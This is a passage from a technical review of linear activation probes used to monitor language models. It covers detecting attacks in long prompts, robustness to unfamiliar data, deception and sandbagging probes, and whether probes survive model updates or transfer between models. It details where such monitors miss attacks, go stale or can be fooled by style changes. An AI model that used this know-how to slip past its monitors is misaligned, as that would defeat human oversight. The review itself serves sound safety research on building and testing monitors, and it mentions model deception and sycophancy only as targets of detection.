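| Rolling means | 3.03 | 1.23 | 42.46 | 2.64 |
| Found by AlphaEvolve | 4.76 | 1.72 | 27.61 | 2.53 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34 | 1.17 | 35.50 | 2.38 |
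| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.06 | 0.7 | 20.65 | 2.04 |

MultiMax nearly eliminated missed attacks in long prompts, but its false alarms made it worse overall than the attention probe. A 20-head version flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. Probes that used rolling means kept most of the benefit with far fewer false alarms. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

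The researchers designed these probes in response to a failure they had observed rather than from a theory of networks. They also automated the search for designs with AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best ones. It tried about 2,500 designs and independently arrived at the idea of taking a maximum. However, the score used to select designs included some long prompts, so its result on long prompts isn't a clean test of generalization from short ones. MultiMax and rolling means need no extra labels, but they rely on a few tokens being enough to reveal an attack.

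The advantage of taking a maximum seems to depend on the change in length. On public datasets without a shift, Kramár and colleagues found that ordinary attention probes on Gemma-2 9B (median AUROC 0.983) did at least as well as MultiMax (0.979). For hallucinations in long answers, *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that other ways of combining all the tokens came within about 3 points of a maximum. A smooth version of the maximum did slightly better on both models tested.

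The differences among the best Gemini probes are within the margin of error, so the results support a family of designs but don't show which is best. A probe can also pass uncertain cases to a language model. When the rolling-means probe sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combined error was lower than that of the probe or the model alone, though these error bars are wide too.

The rolling-means probe solved the problem of length, but it still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of disguised attacks. Its training data included 41 multi-turn attacks and no disguised ones.

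## How well do probes hold up on unfamiliar data?

Researchers designed most of the remedies in the previous section for one known change, such as longer prompts. People who deploy a probe often don't know how the new data will differ, so it helps to know how much the data can change before an ordinary probe fails. Published answers conflict, partly because the tests differ. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) surveyed the literature in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* and found no two works that tested on the same combination of unfamiliar datasets. They built a common test, ProbeDrift, and trained over 2,000 probes on it. Each probe predicts whether a language model's answer is correct, so users can discard the answers most likely to be wrong.

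### Five distances from the training data

ProbeDrift keeps the test data and the number of training examples (1,800) fixed and changes where the training examples come from. For TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the five sources are:

1. TriviaQA itself.
2. Nine other datasets, six of questions and three of texts to summarize.
3. One other question dataset, on medicine.
4. Three summarization datasets.
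5. One summarization dataset.

The score is the prediction-rejection ratio. Stacey and colleagues discard answers one at a time, starting with those the probe trusts least, and track the average quality of the rest. If A is the area under the resulting curve, then

PRR = (A_probe − A_random) / (A_oracle − A_random)

The oracle always discards the worst remaining answer. If random discarding gives an area of 0.60, the oracle 0.90 and the probe 0.75, the ratio is (0.75 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.5. A score of 1 matches the oracle, 0 matches random discarding, and a negative score means that the probe tends to discard good answers first. An answer's quality is its AlignScore, a smaller model's estimate of how well the answer agrees with a reference answer.

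The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three datasets with short answers (about two words) and three with long ones (about 37 words). The baseline, which requires no training, is the probability the model assigned to its own answer.

| Training data | Short: middle-layer probe | Short: last-layer probe | Short: baseline | Long: middle-layer probe | Long: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
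| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| Nine other datasets | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| One dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the middle-layer probe beats the baseline only on familiar data, and only by 0.06. On Gemma-2-9B, it loses even on familiar data, scoring 0.58 to the baseline's 0.64. Of the 11 supervised methods in the main comparison, only one beat the baseline on unfamiliar short answers, in one setting and by 0.02. That method uses the answer's probability as one of its inputs.

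On long answers, the baseline is useless and the probe is well above chance only when it has trained on the same dataset.

The order of the last three rows probably means little, because these figures come from a single random seed. When Stacey and colleagues averaged five seeds on a smaller version of the test, the middle-layer probe's score after training on a different task fell from 0.30 to 0.22. The five sources also differ in several ways, including subject, difficulty and answer length, so the table can't show which difference lowered the scores.

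### Which design choices mattered?

Some choices that hardly affect a probe's score on familiar data matter much more on unfamiliar data. Averaged over both models and three datasets, a middle-layer probe scored 0.58 on familiar data and a last-layer probe scored 0.52. After training on a different task, they scored 0.25 and −0.05. Averaging the activations of all answer tokens was barely better than using only the last token's on familiar data (0.58 against 0.57), but much better after training on a different task (0.25 against 0.09).

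The type of classifier mattered less. When trained on one task and tested on another, a linear probe fitted by gradient descent did as well as the main probe, a small neural network (0.26). But a linear probe fitted with the exact least-squares formula scored only 0.05, so the fitting procedure can matter more than whether the probe is linear. More training data didn't reliably help. On Llama, doubling the training set lowered the different-task score from 0.30 to 0.17, but quadrupling it gave 0.32.

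In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that probes trained on early layers can fail on negated statements, which is one reason to avoid those layers. They trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones, like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were almost perfect on the first kind but had an AUROC of about 0 on the second, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. A probe would behave like this if it detected only whether the city is in the country. By the middle layers, probes trained on the same data worked on both kinds.

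This doesn't explain the weakness of the last layer, which may discard information that the next token doesn't require, as in the belief-state experiments.

### What counts as a correct answer?

The collapse on long answers depends partly on how researchers grade them. Stacey and colleagues also used GPT-5 to label the training data and grade the test answers. The table shows the middle-layer probe's scores on PubmedQA, a set of biomedical questions with long answers.

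| Training labels | Test grades | Same dataset | Nine other datasets | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

The first two rows use identical probes, which score 0.04 under one grader and 0.32 under the other after training on nine other datasets. AlignScore gives low marks to PubmedQA answers that say only "yes" or "no", even though they could be correct, so a probe trained on those marks may partly learn to detect short answers.

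GPT-5 seems to be a better grader than AlignScore, but the evidence is thin. One of the researchers compared 50 pairs of answers in each of three datasets without seeing the scores. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), the researcher's judgments on news summaries, the only long texts in this check, scored 0.52 with GPT-5 and 0.32 with AlignScore, but the margins of error overlap. Even with GPT-5's grades, the probes trained on AlignScore fell from 0.33 to between 0.08 and 0.14 across all three long-answer datasets.

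### Falling back on the model's own confidence

Since the baseline holds up on short answers and the probe doesn't, Stacey and colleagues combined them in a method called Hybrid Back-Off:

1. Measure how far the new activation is from the training activations, using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each direction relative to how much the training data varies along it.
2. Let R be the rank of this distance among the training examples' own distances, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
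3. Give the baseline a weight of R + 0.5, up to a maximum of 1, and give the probe the rest.

At R = 0.2, the baseline gets 70% of the weight and the probe 30%. At R = 0.5 and above, the probe has no influence.

On Llama's short answers, the method scored 0.66 on familiar data and 0.61 after training on nine other datasets, better than either component alone. In the three more distant settings it scored 0.57, the same as the baseline. So it protects users from a bad probe by switching the probe off, which is sensible but doesn't make the probe more robust. It also needs a good baseline. On long answers, it lowered the score on familiar data from 0.32 to 0.20.

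### Does each task have its own direction?

Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes still worked when trained and tested on each dataset separately. The activations therefore contained information about correctness, but they seemed to encode it differently across datasets. The simplest explanation would be that each task has its own direction for correctness.

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue that linear probes for correctness rely on different directions in different tasks. They trained probes on seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, mainly using Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes transferred between similar sets of trivia questions but mostly failed elsewhere, and most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. When they restricted each probe to a few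 entries of the activation, probes for different tasks used almost entirely different entries. Training on six tasks didn't produce a good probe for the seventh, and a more complex probe with 16 small networks did no better.

The failed transfers are good evidence that a probe trained on a few tasks may not work on another. The geometry is weaker evidence, because cosine similarity treats every direction equally, even those along which the data hardly varies. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their cosine similarity is −0.8, so they look almost opposed. But if the two entries of the test activations are uncorrelated and have variances of 100 and 1, the probes' scores have a correlation of 0.83. The disjoint entries are also weaker evidence, because if several entries carry the same information, a sparse probe may use any of them.

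Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, correct for this by weighting the cosine with the covariance of the test data:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

This measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores. On Llama-3.3-70B, it explained 98% of the variance in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. But it can't be used to predict transfer to unlabelled data, because it requires w_B, a probe already trained on the new task.

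In one case, a direction transferred well to a subject whose own direction was nearly perpendicular to it. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, computed directions as mean differences between correct and incorrect answers. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the directions for general science and biology had an absolute cosine similarity below 0.16. Yet choosing answers with the science direction raised accuracy on biology questions by 20 points over choosing the most probable answer, while the biology direction added nothing. The biology direction came from only 10 to 30 examples, so it was probably mostly noise. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the science direction added only 5 points and a direction fitted to that dataset added 42, so some differences between tasks do matter.

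Ying and colleagues also object that failed transfer doesn't rule out a shared direction. Their probes transferred well between five kinds of truth, including logical and fictional truth, but performed close to chance on sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to please the user. However, a single probe trained on all the data, including the sycophantic lies, worked well on all of it.

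However, a probe can succeed on a mixture of tasks without finding anything they share. Suppose that correctness shows up only in the first entry of the activation for task A and only in the second for task B, with the other of these two entries at zero. A probe that adds the two entries works perfectly for both tasks, but would be useless for a task C that uses only the third entry. Similarly, Azizian and colleagues found that adding up their seven separate probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven tasks. Success on a mixture therefore shows that one probe can cover those tasks, but testing whether it learned something more general requires a task left out of training.

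### Is the signal itself fragile?

ProbeDrift tests probes on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) both trained and tested probes on altered text, so that mismatch can't explain a poor result. They altered statements by adding typos or punctuation noise, negating them, changing the word order to sound like Yoda, or translating them into French or Spanish, then probed ten models for whether the statements were true.

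On simple true-or-false statements, probes on Llama-3.1-8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96. Performance fell as the text became more surprising to the model, on all four datasets and with both linear and nonlinear probes. It fell about as fast on questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. Performance fell fastest on the 70-billion-parameter Llama and hardly at all on the small Gemma-3 4B, so larger models weren't more robust.

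Negation was an exception, because a nonlinear probe trained on negated statements could read them as well as the originals. So when probes trained only on ordinary statements fail on negated ones, the failure comes from the probe rather than the representation.

Haller and colleagues conclude that how models represent a statement's truth depends on its superficial resemblance to their training data. That may be too strong for some of the alterations, because a typo in a city's name can make it hard to tell which city is meant, and machine translation can change a statement's meaning. They acknowledge that some of their changes are artificial and that natural paraphrases would make a better test. Still, no choice of training data for the probe would fix the failure they describe.

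### Is the training data too narrow?

Research on deception gives more reason to blame the training data. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple material, such as answers a model gave when told to be honest or dishonest. They reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on more realistic cases, including concealed insider trading. However, probes can transfer well for trivial reasons. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about one subject had an AUROC of 1.000 on lies about two others, but all the examples followed the same template, and the paper notes that the probe may have learned that template.

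Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested linear probes on text in different styles. On ordinary text, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 across four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. According to an online summary of the paper, the average over eight new styles, such as pirate speech and sarcasm, was 0.76 for the 4B model and 0.49 for the 27B model. When Kumar added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four, the AUROC rose to 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. The probe can't simply have memorized the test styles, since it wasn't trained on them. The models already contained a signal that holds across styles, but the original training data was too uniform for the probe to find it.

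Kumar also reports that probing one direction gives an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, and rejects the idea that deception has a single direction. But every linear probe scores activations along a single direction, including the ones that reached 0.998. According to the summary, the low figures come from probes limited to the first principal component. Probes using five components reached at least 0.90 in every model. The result therefore shows that the direction of greatest variance is a poor guide to deception, as Yoo and Skapars also found, but it doesn't show that a linear probe needs more than one direction.

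The summary acknowledges another weakness in the study. A system prompt told the models whether to lie, so the probes may have detected the instruction instead of the deception. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive cases in one dataset, the model answered correctly anyway. These probes could have the same problem as the sandbagging monitors that depended on textual evidence.

### Which experiment would separate the explanations?

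Azizian and colleagues don't expect that training a probe on more tasks will make it work on a new one. Kumar attributes the fragility of probes to narrow data, which suggests that variety should help. But Kumar also found that probes failed to transfer between kinds of deception, and attributes this to geometry, with different kinds represented along separate directions. Both accounts may therefore be right, with narrow data explaining failures on new styles and separate directions explaining failures on new tasks. Kumar and Haller and colleagues disagree more sharply about changes of wording, though they probed for different things. The signal survived rewording in Kumar's study, which probed for an instruction to lie, but faded in Haller and colleagues' study, which probed for the truth of a statement.

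To settle this, researchers could take one model and one property, such as whether an answer is correct, and collect many tasks, each written in several styles. They would leave out one task or style at a time and train probes on 2, 4, 8, 16 and more of the others, with the total number of examples fixed. They would also train a probe directly on the data they left out, to find out how much a probe could achieve there. The explanations predict different results:

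| Explanation | Probe trained on the left-out data | Probe trained on more and more other data |
|---|---|---|
| Each task has its own direction | Good | Stays poor |
| The signal itself is fragile | Poor | Stays poor |
| The training data is too narrow | Good | Approaches the probe trained on the left-out data |

Nobody seems to have run the whole experiment, only parts of it. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained probes on more than 40 datasets and found that more varied training data considerably improved transfer to new tasks, while the number of examples mattered less. Azizian and colleagues may therefore have missed the effect because they trained on only six tasks.

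More varied training data hasn't closed the gap so far, though. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, collected lies from open models in 12 settings and fine-tuned the same models to detect them, which gives a detector far more flexibility than a probe has. The AUROC was 0.95 on kinds of lie included in training but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on kinds left out. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) therefore recommends a separate probe for each kind of deception a developer is worried about. In its tests, the best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108. The second figure is optimistic because it relies on choosing probes with hindsight, and a developer would also have to know in advance which kinds of deception to expect.

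## Do probing results survive a larger, newer or retrained model?

Developers often retrain and replace their models, and each change could break a probe even if the data stays the same. Researchers can refit the probe on labelled activations from the new model, which tests whether the *method* works again. They can also apply the old w and b unchanged to a successor of the same model, which tests whether the *fitted probe* still works.

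Even if researchers can fit a working probe to each model, a probe fitted to one model may not work on another. Suppose harm moves activations along (1, 0) in one model and along (0, 1) in another. Fitting a new probe works in both, but the first model's probe does no better than guessing in the second. Some researchers already rely on reusing probes across models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), for instance, describes ten probes that researchers built on a base model and then used to score a model organism's activations.

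Reusing an old probe on a new model saves the most work when the labels depend on the model. If the label is whether the model's own answer is correct, each new model needs new labels. If the label depends only on the prompt, such as whether a request is harmful, developers who kept their data can run the old prompts through the new model and refit the probe.

### What can two models share?

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways a finding about one model could hold in another. Components of the two models might serve the same function, sit at a similar depth, appear at the same stage of training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy the same region of weight space or activation space. A probe can be refitted on the second model if some direction in each model serves the same function, but it can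 be reused without refitting only if the direction itself is nearly the same.

Trott studied when attention heads that attend to the previous token form during training, and in which layer. The study used four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs per size that differed only in their random seed. The heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, and one curve fitted to all the runs explained 95% of the variance in the strongest head's attention to the previous token. The layer varied more than the timing. In the smallest model, the heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, so retraining a model with a new seed can put the same function in a different layer. The experiment measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions, and the models were tiny.

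One objection is that if researchers can automate their methods, they can rerun them on every new model. Trott replies that they would still need a theory to describe how models resemble each other. But for someone who only wants a working monitor, the objection is a good one, because refitting a linear probe takes little compute once the labels exist.

### Refitting probes in larger models

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, refitted probes in 20 base models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They built six datasets on truth, sycophancy, policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection. Each dataset pairs texts that differ only in the words that decide the label, so a probe can learn little about the label from general vocabulary. They measured error as 1 − AUROC.

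With a million labels, the error fell as a power law in the number of parameters N, in billions:

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

For truth in the Qwen2.5 family, A is 0.15 and α is 0.22. The measured error fell from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.056 in the largest. The table shows how much each doubling of model size reduces the error on the same task.

| Family | Sizes tested | Error is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
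| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 4 | 4 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | 0.93 |

If these rates continued, halving the error would require a Qwen3.5 model about six times as large or a Ministral-3 model hundreds of times as large. OLMo-3 doesn't test the law because it has only two data points, and a line always fits two points.

Larger models also need fewer labels. With D labels, the error is about

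E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

The error starts at 0.5, the same as guessing, and falls towards E(N). For truth in Qwen2.5, B is 3,400. With 1,000 labels, the formula gives an error of 0.42 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.27 for one with 16 billion. With 100,000 labels, it gives 0.16 and 0.09.

Wu and Wei fitted the laws to a family's smaller models and predicted the next model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. Extending a straight line through the last two models was that accurate in 54% of cases. The laws' predictions are useful for planning, although being off by 0.02 is a large miss when the error itself is 0.06.

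The error on truth may have fallen partly because larger models have learned more facts. For example, one statement in the dataset concerns which branch of the US military Bruce Darnell served in, and a model that never learned this can't encode whether the statement is true. But the error also fell with model size on the other five tasks, including the one on harmful requests.

The test data for these results resembled the training data, so they don't show that larger models make probes more robust to unfamiliar data. In Kumar's study of deception, the probe on the largest model did worst on new styles. Accuracy also doesn't always improve smoothly with size. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that probes for information given earlier in the prompt were near chance in Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, but had similar accuracy, between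 0.65 and 0.71, in all the models with at least 1 billion.

### Near-perfect probes that disagree

Probes that do well in several models may still have learned different things. In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, Cadile (2025) fitted mean-difference probes for empathy in Phi-3-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and an uncensored version of Llama-3.1-8B. The probes were trained on 35 pairs of texts. In each pair, one text was written under instructions to put human wellbeing first and the other to put the task first. On 15 further pairs, the probe at the best layer of each model had an AUROC of 0.996 to 1.00.

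Cadile then ran 12 new texts through all three models. Phi-3's probe had a correlation of 0.71 with human ratings of empathy, compared with −0.06 for Qwen's and 0.18 for the Llama model's. Cadile concludes that the direction for empathy is specific to each model.

The experiment can't support that conclusion, because Cadile applied each probe only to its own model's activations. The low correlations could also be due to chance. With 12 texts, the 95% interval around −0.06 runs from about −0.6 to 0.5. If the disagreement is real, the training data is a likelier cause. The two kinds of text differ in style as well as empathy, so the probes could have learned different cues that all separate the original pairs. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) gives better evidence of differences between models. Its probes were 77–81% accurate in their own model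 but 50–69% accurate on aligned activations from another.

### Reuse after distillation and instruction tuning

A successor trained from the same base model is a more promising case, because it starts with the base model's weights. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos fitted probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's instruction-tuned chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its larger model R1.

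The training data was XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos always tested the probe on types of prompt it hadn't trained on. The table shows the AUROC of the base model's probe and, in brackets, the AUROC of a probe refitted on the successor. The angles are how far the safety direction (the mean difference between unsafe and safe prompts) rotated from the base model to the successor.

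| Base model | On the base model | On the distilled model | Rotation | On the chat model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 (0.881) | 35° | 0.872 (0.899) | 34° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 (0.930) | 35° | 0.925 (0.948) | 24° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 (0.923) | 31° | 0.926 (0.951) | 17° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 (0.958) | 31° | 0.938 (0.948) | 17° |

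The directions rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. A refitted probe still did better than the reused one in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. A somewhat larger loss is also possible. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval extends to a loss of 0.045, and Tsatsos warns that the intervals are too narrow because the test rounds share most of their training data.

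Distillation also rotated directions unrelated to safety by comparable amounts. Tsatsos tested this with 38 control directions built from labels such as whether a prompt starts with "How".

### Why a rotation need not hurt

A probe scores an activation h as w·h, so changes to h perpendicular to w don't affect the score. Suppose the class means in the base model differ by (2, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the probe is w = (1, 0). In the successor model, the means differ by (2, 1.4). This difference has rotated by 35 degrees, but the gap along w is still 2, so the old probe's AUROC remains 0.92. A refitted probe could also use the second entry and reach 0.96. This matches the table, where the old probes held steady and refitted ones did slightly better.

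More generally, let d′ be the distance between the class averages of the scores, divided by the spread within each class. If the scores are Gaussian with equal spreads,

AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

If the clouds of activations are equally round and the old probe points along the old mean difference, a rotation by θ leaves the old probe with cos θ of the separation that a refitted probe would have. At 35 degrees, the old probe keeps 82% of the separation, and its AUROC falls by much less than 18%. For the distilled Llama model, where a refitted probe reached an AUROC of 0.930, the formula predicts 0.886 for the old probe, and Tsatsos measured 0.897.

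In all four distilled models, the old probe kept between 88% and 98% of the separation, more than the formula predicts. Part of the rotation may lie in directions that don't affect these probes' outputs. The angle is also measured between mean differences, whereas the probes' weights come from logistic regression. Tsatsos treats this result as exploratory, and the chat models don't show the same pattern.

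A rotation can still make a probe useless. If the classes in the successor differed by (0, 2) instead, the old probe would do no better than chance. The angle alone is a poor guide to whether a probe still works, so developers should test the old probe directly on labelled examples from the successor.

### What the surviving probe reads

Tsatsos also trained text-only classifiers to find out how much the wording alone could explain. On XSTest, the best one had an AUROC of 0.728, 0.15 to 0.20 lower than the probes on the base models. On OR-Bench, the probes' lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20.

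The base models' probes flagged 59–81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. But they also flagged 29–42% of benign prompts that sound harmful. So these probes detect the appearance of harm as well as actual harm, which may explain some of their success at transfer.

The cut-off didn't carry over as well as the ranking. On the distilled models, the same probes with the same cut-off flagged 38–68% of the benign but alarming prompts. AUROC may not reflect such a change, because it doesn't depend on the cut-off. Changing the dataset had an even larger effect. A cut-off that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

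### Monitors that go stale

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found more failures. The study applied routine updates, including quantization, LoRA and QLoRA, to instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small matrices that add to its weights, and developers can keep these matrices separate or merge them into the model. QLoRA does the same on a quantized model. Duan froze probes for four properties at six layers and tested them after each update, which gave 2,520 results.

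| Update | Median change in AUROC | Fell by at least 0.05 | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three kinds) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 2% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| Merged LoRA | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Quantization aims to preserve what the model computes, so it makes sense that it did little harm. Fine-tuning has no such aim.

How often probes degraded depended as much on the property they detected as on the update. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests for private information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for a monitor that Duan calls "refusal-compliance". Excluding quantization, which accounts for a third of these tests, the figure is over 80% for private information and at most 12% for refusal-compliance.

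### Why the results differ

The refusal-compliance monitor uses XSTest, as Tsatsos did, so the two studies largely agree where they overlap. Despite its name, the monitor distinguishes safe from unsafe prompts, not refusals from answers. Its stability therefore doesn't show that a probe for refusal would still work after developers retrain how a model refuses.

The failures of Duan's other monitors more likely come from the kind of fine-tuning than from its amount or the choice of layer. Duan's probes for harmful requests got worse mainly after fine-tuning on safety, and hardly changed after fine-tuning on privacy. The probes for private information look for specific details, such as a person's data, and Duan suggests that such details occupy directions with little variance, which fine-tuning displaces more easily. The amount of fine-tuning seems to matter less, since DeepSeek's 800,000 examples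 did little damage to the XSTest probes. The choice of layer probably doesn't explain the failures either, since Tsatsos also checked mean-difference probes at every layer and the largest average loss was 0.030.

The studies also differ in how they read the prompt. Duan used the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, while Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of the raw text. Testing all four of Duan's monitors on Tsatsos's successor models, with both ways of reading the prompt, would help distinguish between these explanations.

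Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that whether a direction transfers between the same two models depends on the property it represents. They applied mean-difference probes for truth from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to its chat version. Accuracy was between 2.3 points lower and 3.8 points higher than with the chat model's own probes. The refusal direction didn't transfer. Removing the chat model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction left them at 95%. This was a test of steering, so it doesn't show how well the base model's direction would detect refusals in the chat model. The contrast between truth and refusal is still plausible, because the base model refused only 21% of these requests and further training created most of the behaviour.

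### Recovering a stale probe

In Duan's experiments, fine-tuning usually moved the information instead of erasing it. Refitted probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance in a sample of 42 tests.

Duan also repaired probes without labels by running the same prompts through the old and updated models, fitting a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and giving the mapped activations to the old probe. This repaired all 111 stale probes in a separate set of 216 tests. A probe only had to recover half of its lost AUROC to count as repaired, which is lenient, but average AUROC came close to full recovery. For private information, it returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. The repair failed when Duan shuffled the pairs of activations.

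Leask and Al Moubayed, in work for the MATS research programme, build probes that can follow such changes. They write a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten activations, without losing performance on the task:

w = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + a₁₀h₁₀

A developer could store the ten texts and their weights instead of w. After an update, the developer could run the texts through the new model and combine the ten new activations using the same weights to get a new direction. If the update changed every activation by the same affine map, from h to Ah + b, and the weights add up to zero, then b cancels and the new direction is Aw.

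For example, let w be (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0). Suppose an update turns every activation (x, y) into (5 − y, 5 + x), which is a quarter turn plus a shift. The two stored texts now give (4, 8) and (4, 6), so the new direction is (0, 2). It reads the second entry, which now holds the information, whereas the old direction would still read the first. Every score rises by 10, so the ranking is unchanged but the cut-off must also rise by 10.

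If the update also stretches some directions more than others, the new direction needs the Fisher discriminant's correction for covariance too.

Leask and Al Moubayed report that, in some cases, simple transformations of this kind partly explain why a base model's probe does poorly on a fine-tuned version. This agrees with Duan's repairs. However, a sum of activations can't recover a property that the new model no longer encodes, or encodes in a way no affine map can describe.

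## Can a learned map carry a probe to a different model?

Duan's linear repairs connected two versions of the same model. Unrelated models, such as a LLaMA and a Gemma, may have activations of different lengths and may arrange the same information differently. If the difference is mostly a change of coordinates, a developer could learn that change from ordinary text and carry a probe across without labelling any of the new model's activations.

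### Fitting the map

To fit a map from model A to model B, a researcher runs the same unlabelled texts through both models and records a pair of activations, h_A and h_B, for each text. Ridge regression then finds the matrix M and the vector b that minimize

Σ ‖h_B − Mh_A − b‖² + α‖M‖²

The sum runs over the texts. The second term penalizes large entries in M, which limits how much noise the map can fit. The researcher picks α by testing on held-out texts. M doesn't have to be square, so the two models can have different widths. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 12,800 neutral texts made from 6,400 Wikipedia sentences, each used both whole and cut in half.

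### Why probes and steering vectors move by different rules

Suppose h_B = Mh_A with M = diag(2, 1/2). Then the activation (3, 4) in model A corresponds to (6, 2) in model B.

Adding the steering vector (1, 1) to (3, 4) gives (4, 5), which corresponds to (8, 2.5) in model B. Model B's activation therefore changes by (2, 1/2), which is M times the original steering vector. If the map also included a shift b, the shift would cancel because it would be added to both activations.

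A carried probe should give a text the same score in both models. Suppose a text's activations are (3, 4) in model A and (6, 2) in model B. The probe (1, 1) gives the text a score of 3 + 4 = 7 in model A, and the carried probe (1/2, 2) also gives it 3 + 4 = 7 in model B. The probe's weights have to shrink where M, the map from A to B, stretches the activations, and grow where M shrinks them, so w_B = (M⁻¹)ᵀw_A.

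Moving a probe by the steering rule, which is the wrong rule for probes, can reverse a ranking. A second text with activation (4, 2) in model A scores 6, below the first text's 7. Its activation in model B is (8, 1), and the probe (1/2, 2) again gives it 6. The steering rule would produce the probe (2, 1/2) instead, which gives the first text 13 and the second 16.5.

When the models have different widths, M has no inverse. Researchers therefore fit a second regression in the opposite direction, h_A ≈ Nh_B + c, and substitute it into the probe's score:

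w_A · h_A ≈ (Nᵀw_A) · h_B + w_A · c

So M transfers steering vectors and Nᵀ transfers probes. The constant term changes the probe's cut-off but not its AUROC. If the map is a rotation, its inverse equals its transpose, so Nᵀ = M and the same matrix transfers both.

### Where the idea comes from

Researchers who study image classifiers have long used *model stitching*, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple learned map. Two studies from 2025 applied similar maps to language models. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) carried probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders between models of different sizes in the same family. They trained a map in each direction, and trained the two together so that each would undo the other.

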